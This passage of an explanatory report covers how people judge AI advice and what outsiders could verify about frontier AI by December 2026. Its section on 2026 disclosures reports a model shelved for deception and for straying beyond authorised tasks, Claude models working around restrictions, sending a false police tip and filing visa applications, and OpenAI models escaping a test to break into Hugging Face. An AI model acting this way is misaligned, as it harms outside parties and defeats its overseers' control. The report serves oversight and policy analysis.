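| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers' approval was therefore a very weak signal of accuracy. Suppose they judged 1,000 GPT-3 answers, 560 good and 440 poor. At these rates they would accept 532 of the good answers and 383 of the poor ones. An accepted answer would have a 58% chance of being good, compared with 56% before anyone read it. Rejection would be more informative but much less common, because readers would reject only 85 answers, 57 of them poor.

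The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it looks. Forum replies can be hurried and confusing, and one began "2 difficulties with: this question". The physicians who rated GPT-3's accuracy also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers. Other physicians, who rated the AI's and doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy, so some of the answers labelled "low accuracy" may have been more accurate than the label suggests.

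Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran a similar test with legal advice. They showed British adults 18 short cases about traffic, planning and property law. For each participant, ChatGPT had answered half of the cases and specialist lawyers had answered the rest. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

When participants did not know the source, they rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 new participants, the gap was smaller but in the same direction. When the researchers named the source, the gap almost disappeared, mainly because people rated the lawyers' advice higher.

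Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred ChatGPT's answers because they mistook complexity for quality. ChatGPT's language was more complex by a standard readability formula. Length can't explain the preference, since ChatGPT's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170. Lawyers also tend to hedge, because a client can sue them for negligence.

The researchers did not check whether the advice was correct, so the preference for ChatGPT may or may not have been a mistake. In one of their examples, a householder was building a metal fence, and the council had told him to use plain timber. ChatGPT advised him to comply. The lawyer said that unless the house was listed or in a protected area, he didn't need planning permission as long as the fence met certain rules, which covered its height but not its colour or material. If the lawyer was right, someone who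 followed ChatGPT might have given up a legal fence and would probably never have found out.

### Medical disclaimers

Early chatbots often warned users that they were not doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how common these warnings were by putting 500 medical questions, based on common internet searches, to models released in different years. In these tests, run in early 2025, the warnings appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

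The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The decline was also uneven. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers in 2024, while its 2025 successor included them in 2.1%. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give advice. They did not count suggestions to see a doctor, so the models may have remained more cautious than these figures imply.

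The old disclaimers were little help in identifying bad answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo added them to 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines.

In a separate test with medical images, the more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers. A missing disclaimer was therefore, if anything, weak evidence of a better model, but it was little help in judging whether the model had read a particular X-ray correctly.

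Sharma and colleagues fear that users will now mistake fluent answers for advice that a clinician has approved. That is plausible, but they did not test any users. Chatbots may also display a general warning outside the answer, such as the one Schneiders and colleagues recorded from ChatGPT in August 2024: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A notice that appears beside every answer may remind people to check, but it can't help them choose which answers to check.

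### High exam scores

A **benchmark** is a standard set of questions that researchers use to compare models. The best models score nearly perfectly on medical licensing exams, which sounds like strong evidence that they can help patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models help people.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that someone might face at home, such as a sudden, severe headache on a night out. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, which for most people was a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

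When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. These users were no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and significantly worse at naming conditions.

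| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a user | User named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss happened because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but a model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

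Users also did little better than chance when choosing among the model's suggestions. A model typically mentioned about two conditions, and 34% of the conditions mentioned were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those that users put in their final answers.

Bean and colleagues also compared these results with the models' scores on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Across the scenarios, exam scores were largely unrelated to how well users did. With only ten scenarios and three models, the study was too small to rule out a modest relationship, but it does show that a high score does not guarantee good results for users.

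Simulated patients, played by another language model in place of the human participants, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. This was far more often than real people did, and the simulated results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

The participants were imagining symptoms, and the models date from 2024. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the best models now rival or exceed physicians on demanding diagnostic tasks. A newer model might also be better at asking for missing details, which would reduce the first kind of loss. Higher exam scores can't show whether it is better at this, because an exam question already contains the details a patient might forget to mention.

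### Names, badges and safety documents

A famous name is weak evidence of quality for goods that buyers can't easily judge even after using them, such as medical advice today and patent medicines in the past. An AI company may also sell several models under one name and replace them often, so past experience with the name can be a poor guide to the latest model.

A product with millions of users is likely to be convenient and free of obvious faults, such as writing code that often fails to run. But its popularity is only weak evidence that it avoids mistakes users can't see.

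Compliance badges usually concern how a company is run more than whether its AI gives correct answers. A SOC 2 report, for example, gives an accounting firm's opinion of a company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI. Both can help a business choose a supplier, but a company could meet either standard and still sell a chatbot that gives wrong drug doses. A badge's value also depends on how strictly someone checked the company, as the TRUSTe privacy seal showed.

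A label certifying the AI system itself would seem more relevant, but general-purpose systems such as language models are hard to certify because, as Paaßen and colleagues point out, people use them far beyond the purposes for which developers trained them. A certifier can test whether a program detects tumours in a certain kind of scan, but it is much harder to test a chatbot that one customer uses to plan meals and another to manage epilepsy. Paaßen and colleagues also think people can sensibly trust a system for some tasks and distrust it for others.

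AI companies also publish safety policies, which set out the dangers they intend to test for and what they will do if they find them. Careless companies can write a good policy as well as careful ones can, so the policy alone is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger when outsiders can see the company following its policy even when this hurts its business, for instance by delaying a profitable product.

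A model report, often called a system card, describes tests of a particular model and gives the results. This is more informative than a promise, but the company that made the model usually chooses what to include. Suppose two equally good models take the same 20 tests and each wins ten by chance. If each company publishes only the ten tests its model won, both reports will show a model that beats its rival on every test listed.

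Bad news in a model report is often more credible than good news, because the company had a reason to leave the bad news out. But counting the reported faults can mislead, as it did with the auditors in Gujarat, because a company that looks harder will find more of them.

| What people see | What it can establish | What they may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| High exam score | The model answers exam questions well | People who consult it will make good decisions |
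| Many users | People find the product useful | Someone would have noticed any serious errors |
| Compliance badge | The company met a standard for its procedures | The answers are accurate |
| Safety policy | The company has stated its intentions | The company carries them out, and they are sufficient |
| Model report | The model got certain results on certain tests | The model is safe for the reader's own purpose |

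### The cost of too little trust

People can also lose out by rejecting good advice from an AI system. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) calls this undertrust and notes that it can cause harm in medicine. The paper contrasts it with calibrated trust, in which a person's confidence matches what the system can do.

As models improve, undertrust accounts for a larger share of users' mistakes. Shekar's participants rejected 5% of GPT-3's good answers and 13% of its poor ones. If they judged a newer model at the same rates, and 950 of its 1,000 answers were good, they would reject about 48 good answers and six or seven poor ones. Nearly nine in ten rejections would be mistakes, and they would still accept more than 40 poor answers. The same instincts would help users less with the better model, even though users would be much safer overall.

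Some users gain a great deal from AI. In the trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed diseases of the joints and immune system. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model diagnosed it correctly and none of the others did. The students may have succeeded where Bean's participants failed because they knew which symptoms mattered, though the two trials differed in other ways.

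People learn from errors they can see. Bean and colleagues saw some participants steer a conversation away from a model's mistake. The researchers also warn that occasional errors could lead people to ignore a model's advice altogether, which would be an overreaction if the advice was still better than the alternatives.

### What helps people judge

Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's wording can be useful if it matches the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" appears only when the probability is low. They tested this on their existing data, without a new experiment, by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match. In these cases, participants' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

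The participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, though, probably because they had no other source to consult. By contrast, a patient who reads that a chatbot is unsure about a dose can ask a pharmacist. The method also requires an honest company and a model whose probabilities are roughly right. In the experiment, "I am sure" raised confidence whether or not the model's certainty was justified, so a company could use the phrase to win undeserved trust for its model.

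Haritz and colleagues propose teaching calibrated trust in schools, arguing that people who understand how a system works can put its errors in context. In one of their lessons, children sort animal cards by hand, draw the rules as a decision tree and then write them as a program. The team has not tested whether the lessons improve judgement, and knowing how a program sorts animals may not help much with a chatbot's advice about medicines. Schneiders and colleagues cite more direct evidence from another field, where short interactive training sessions helped people tell real news headlines from fake ones. They suggest similar training for AI-written text, although recognising that an AI wrote something is different from knowing whether it is true.

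Users can also test a chatbot themselves. One of Bean's participants seems to have deliberately held back some information about the symptoms, then used it to check the conditions the model suggested. The model could have failed that test, so passing it was evidence, though only about that one answer.

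## What has been verified about frontier AI by December 2026

A user who tests a chatbot at home learns how good one answer was on one day. She doesn't have the access needed to check whether the company keeps her medical questions private, or whether the chatbot would help a stranger break into her bank account.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the products built on them. People who rely on it usually assume at least four things: that the answers are accurate, that data and models are secure, that safeguards stop criminals from misusing the models, and that the models stay within their instructions. Somebody has tested each assumption, but the testers' access and freedom to publish vary widely.

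| Claim | Who tests it | Their access | Who pays | Would a failure become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are accurate | University researchers and the companies | Researchers mostly have what any user has | Mostly universities and research funders, for outside studies | Usually, but often after the company has replaced the model |
| Data and models are secure | The companies and the security firms they hire | Internal systems, within an agreed scope | The company | Often only if the company discloses it or a law requires it to |
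| Safeguards stop misuse | The companies, government institutes and private evaluators | Sometimes the model before release, and occasionally internal documents | Taxpayers for the institutes, otherwise often the company | In part, and often after the company has fixed it |
| Models stay within their instructions | Mainly the companies | Companies have full records, and outsiders see what companies show them | Mainly the company | Mainly if the company reports it |

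### Who has tested what

Outsiders can test a model's accuracy more freely than its other properties. Researchers can ask a chatbot about drug doses without permission, and they have published bad results as well as good ones. But each study covers a narrow topic, and the models may be old by the time it appears, as they were in Bean and colleagues' study of people given fictional symptoms. Standard sets of exam questions are quicker to run, but Brundage and colleagues warn that some are poor and that others may have leaked into the models' training data, in which case a high score may partly reflect memorised answers.

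Security is much harder to judge from outside. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's **weights**, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier AI companies that have had research secrets stolen, and think there have probably been many more cases. They also note that a company may protect its public product well and its training computers badly. A favourable report on the product would then be correct, but it would mislead anyone who assumed it covered the weights.

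Governments have done some of the more thorough tests of safeguards against misuse. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that the companies then fixed. In a few cases, government testers have also seen internal documents and the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. They don't risk losing a client by reporting a failure, but they have depended on companies for access. When a safeguard survives a test, it is also hard to tell whether the safeguard is strong or the testers weren't skilled enough to defeat it.

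Few outsiders have been able to check whether models stay within their instructions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, although each might be lenient if it expects the same in return.

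In December 2025, most outside evaluators still had no more access than ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. Companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators test the changes, and didn't always name the evaluators they used. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a company acted on what an evaluator told it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines that question using public evidence, which leaves out whatever companies and evaluators settled in private.

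### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four **AI Assurance Levels** (AALs) in January 2026 to show how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
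|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems in more depth, samples of records, and staff in different departments | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
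| AAL-3, high | Years | Any model, process or decision, including the weights | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

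Suppose a company claims that its chatbot won't help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. At AAL-1, auditors would spend a few weeks trying to get such help, both with and without the company's filters. They might report that they found no evidence in that time that the chatbot could give it. They would largely have to take the company's word that the version they tested is the one the public uses.

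At AAL-2, they would check that for themselves. They would also repeat some of the company's own tests and ask staff whether managers followed the rules for releasing a model. At AAL-3, they could look for a second model that the company uses internally with fewer safeguards. At AAL-4, they would assume the company was trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues compare this level with verifying an arms-control treaty, and think agreements on AI between the United States and China might require it.

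Suppose a company undergoing an AAL-2 audit lists 200 tests and has misreported ten of them. If the auditors repeat 20 tests chosen at random, they have about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten. But if the company left those ten off the list, repeating listed tests would never reveal them. To find them, the auditors would need to examine records the company had not selected, which is closer to AAL-3.

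Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the highest level anyone had reached when they wrote, and count METR's review of Anthropic's report among the first examples of it. They accept that some other industries would not call such limited work an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. Nobody could yet audit at either of the top two levels, and the dates in the table assumed that large investments would begin soon.

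Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or test products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so their employers could gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason for caution about their case that the industry needs auditing, but less of a reason to doubt their admission that nobody can yet deliver the most thorough audits.

In September 2026 six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House on AI safety. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also promised to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The year-end deadline applies only to hiring the auditors, who have no deadline for finishing their work.

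Each company will apparently hire its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai has a stake in the rules as the head of a firm that sells AI assurance. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, similarly asks whether Anthropic's way of admitting independent evaluators will lead to meaningful oversight.

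### What the law requires

Governments have started to demand information from AI companies, but few laws require an independent audit.

| Place | Status in December 2026 | Main duties of large developers | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Keep technical documents, and supply information on request | Officials may evaluate a model themselves |
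| California | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 15 days | No audit required |
| New York | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No audit required, but companies must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Illinois | Starts in 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Independent audit every year |

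The European Union has the strongest powers. The European Commission can now demand documents, get access to models for testing and order a company to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could report problems that a company had left out of its documents.

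Using these powers takes skilled staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both states make large developers publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027 and that it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days. Companies also have until 1 January to register through a portal New York opened in November, according to Chip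 Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

New York's law would do little for a man who asks a chatbot about his tablets, because wrong medical advice is not a catastrophic risk under the law, however many people follow it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without human supervision, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

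The duty to report incidents is narrow too. Under the Act, theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury, or if a catastrophe follows. A company whose weights had been copied without visible harm so far might therefore have nothing to report. The Act also exempts incident reports from public-records requests. From 2028 the governor and legislative leaders will receive a yearly summary with anonymous, combined figures, so they might not learn whose models were involved.

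The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is about the price of a single AAL-2 audit, and it is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the companies subject to the law's main duties, which apply only above $500 million in annual revenue.

Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly audit. Its law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California has passed two bills to set standards for AI auditors and ban unregistered ones, and Virginia is studying whether to license them. The coalition campaigned for such laws and advised on the Illinois bill. The value of the audits will depend on details such as who picks the auditor and how much of each report the public can read.

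There is no equivalent federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI news publication Transformer, described three major proposals in Congress, but none had passed by early December.

### What companies found and disclosed in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model had reportedly shown more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

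OpenAI gives up a lot when it holds back a finished model, which suggests that it takes its tests seriously, but this is much weaker evidence of how well the tests work. To judge that, outsiders would also need to know how often problems turned up later in models that had passed.

In October Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that in most cases a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

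One of the models sent a false tip to a police website in July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had received the tip, but it went to spam, and they could not have known from an ordinary spam message that an AI company's test had gone wrong.

A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had also submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that this led to the first action by the White House's new AI task force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the task force told AI companies to report such incidents.

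European officials had already had a similar experience. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

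These cases show that companies look for failures and sometimes publish embarrassing ones, but also that outsiders depend heavily on them to do so. New York's law might not have reduced that dependence in the police website case, because it treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is hurt, or if the model was deceiving its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

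A second, independent search could show how many incidents the companies missed, which the number of disclosed incidents can't. Suppose a company's staff find 20 incidents in a year of records. An outside team then searches the same records and finds ten, five of which are already on the company's list. The staff therefore caught half of what the outsiders found. If they caught half of all incidents, there were about 40 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about 15 would still be unknown.

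Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that every incident is equally easy to find, so if some are hard for anyone to spot, the real total is higher than the estimate. It also requires outsiders who can search a company's records, which ordinary users and most evaluators can't do.

### Why driverless cars are easier to check

Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week in American cities. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

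Waymo did the analysis itself, so it chose the methods and the comparison. But a crash that injures someone usually leaves a damaged car and a police report, and the injured person has good reason to complain, so Waymo would find it hard to hide many such crashes. Other researchers can count them and argue about whether the human drivers were comparable.

Road crashes in the United States kill about one person for every 80 million miles driven. At that rate, these 270 million miles would bring only three or four deaths, too few to compare death rates precisely. A good average can also hide a specific weakness. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure, a failure that a passenger could not have predicted from the injury figures.

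Nobody has the equivalent of crashes per mile for medical advice from chatbots. The AI company knows how many questions people asked, but rarely learns what happened to those people afterwards. A hospital sees patients who took the wrong dose, but may not know whether a chatbot suggested it. Researchers would also have to decide what to compare the chatbot with, since some users would otherwise have asked a doctor and others would have asked nobody.

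AI companies and hospitals could learn more about how often chatbots' mistakes hurt people by linking their records, with patients' permission. Until someone does, controlled studies are the best substitute. They can measure how often a chatbot is wrong on a chosen set of cases, but not how often its mistakes hurt people in ordinary use.

### Would a billion users notice?

More than a billion people use AI, and their use is the largest test ever run for obvious faults. Users and journalists also report some more serious failures. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the latest 300 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such failures.

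But users can only report what they notice. If a billion people each asked a chatbot one health question a month, and one answer in 100,000 caused serious harm, 10,000 people would be harmed every month. Yet a doctor with 2,000 patients, all of whom used the chatbot, would see a case only about once every four years, and would probably blame the patient's illness. The 3/n rule for test flights doesn't work here because it requires people to notice failures.

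Users provide even less evidence about the other claims. Someone who tricks a chatbot into helping with a crime won't report that the safeguards failed, and nobody can tell from using a chatbot whether its weights have been stolen.

### Could early rules fix the wrong standard?

Critics of early regulation worry that it will lock in tests that turn out to be useless. The American steamboat law of 1838 gives them some support, since it ordered crews to release steam at landings, which could make an explosion more likely. AI changes far faster than steamboats did, and Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

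New York's new legal definition of frontier AI may already be going out of date. It covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier AI by what a model can do, because capability is more closely related to the danger. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, the law won't cover some dangerous models.

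The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that outpaces detailed rules. California and New York mostly follow this approach by letting each company write its own safety framework and then holding the company to it. This avoids imposing a bad test on everyone, but a company can be punished for breaking a promise it didn't have to make, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less.

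A badly designed audit could have a similar effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company sued over bad medical advice might point to a clean audit that covered only cyberattacks.

The objection is strongest against rules that name a particular test or threshold. It is much weaker against rules about who can see the records, who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor may publish, because those rules would still be useful if everyone changed their minds about which tests to run.

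### Liability and insurance instead of audits

Some people would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause and leave them to decide how to prevent it. Insurers would then have their own reasons to check, as they did with boilers. The SAFE AI Act, one of the proposals in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. New York's law, by contrast, gives injured people no new right to sue.

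Liability could work well where the harm is obvious. If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, the company knows what it lost and which program did it. It could claim on an insurance policy or sue the developer, and the insurer would soon learn which agents were expensive to cover. A patient whose kidneys slowly get worse has a much weaker case, as shoe-shop customers harmed by X-rays did.

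AI losses may also be harder to insure than boiler explosions. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 factories with one boiler each, and each boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in a year. The insurer can expect about one claim a year and set its prices accordingly. Now suppose it covers 1,000 businesses that all use the same AI model, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous fault each year. The average number of claims is the same, but they would all arrive together, possibly after centuries without any. The insurer could collect premiums for decades without learning whether it had charged enough, and a single fault could then bankrupt it within a week.

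Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have excluded AI-related harm from their policies altogether, and suggest that audits could supply the information insurers need to cover it. A company that specialises in AI insurance has already proposed a standard for assessing the risk. An insurer that set prices without such information would be relying on the AI developer's word, much as the developer's users do.
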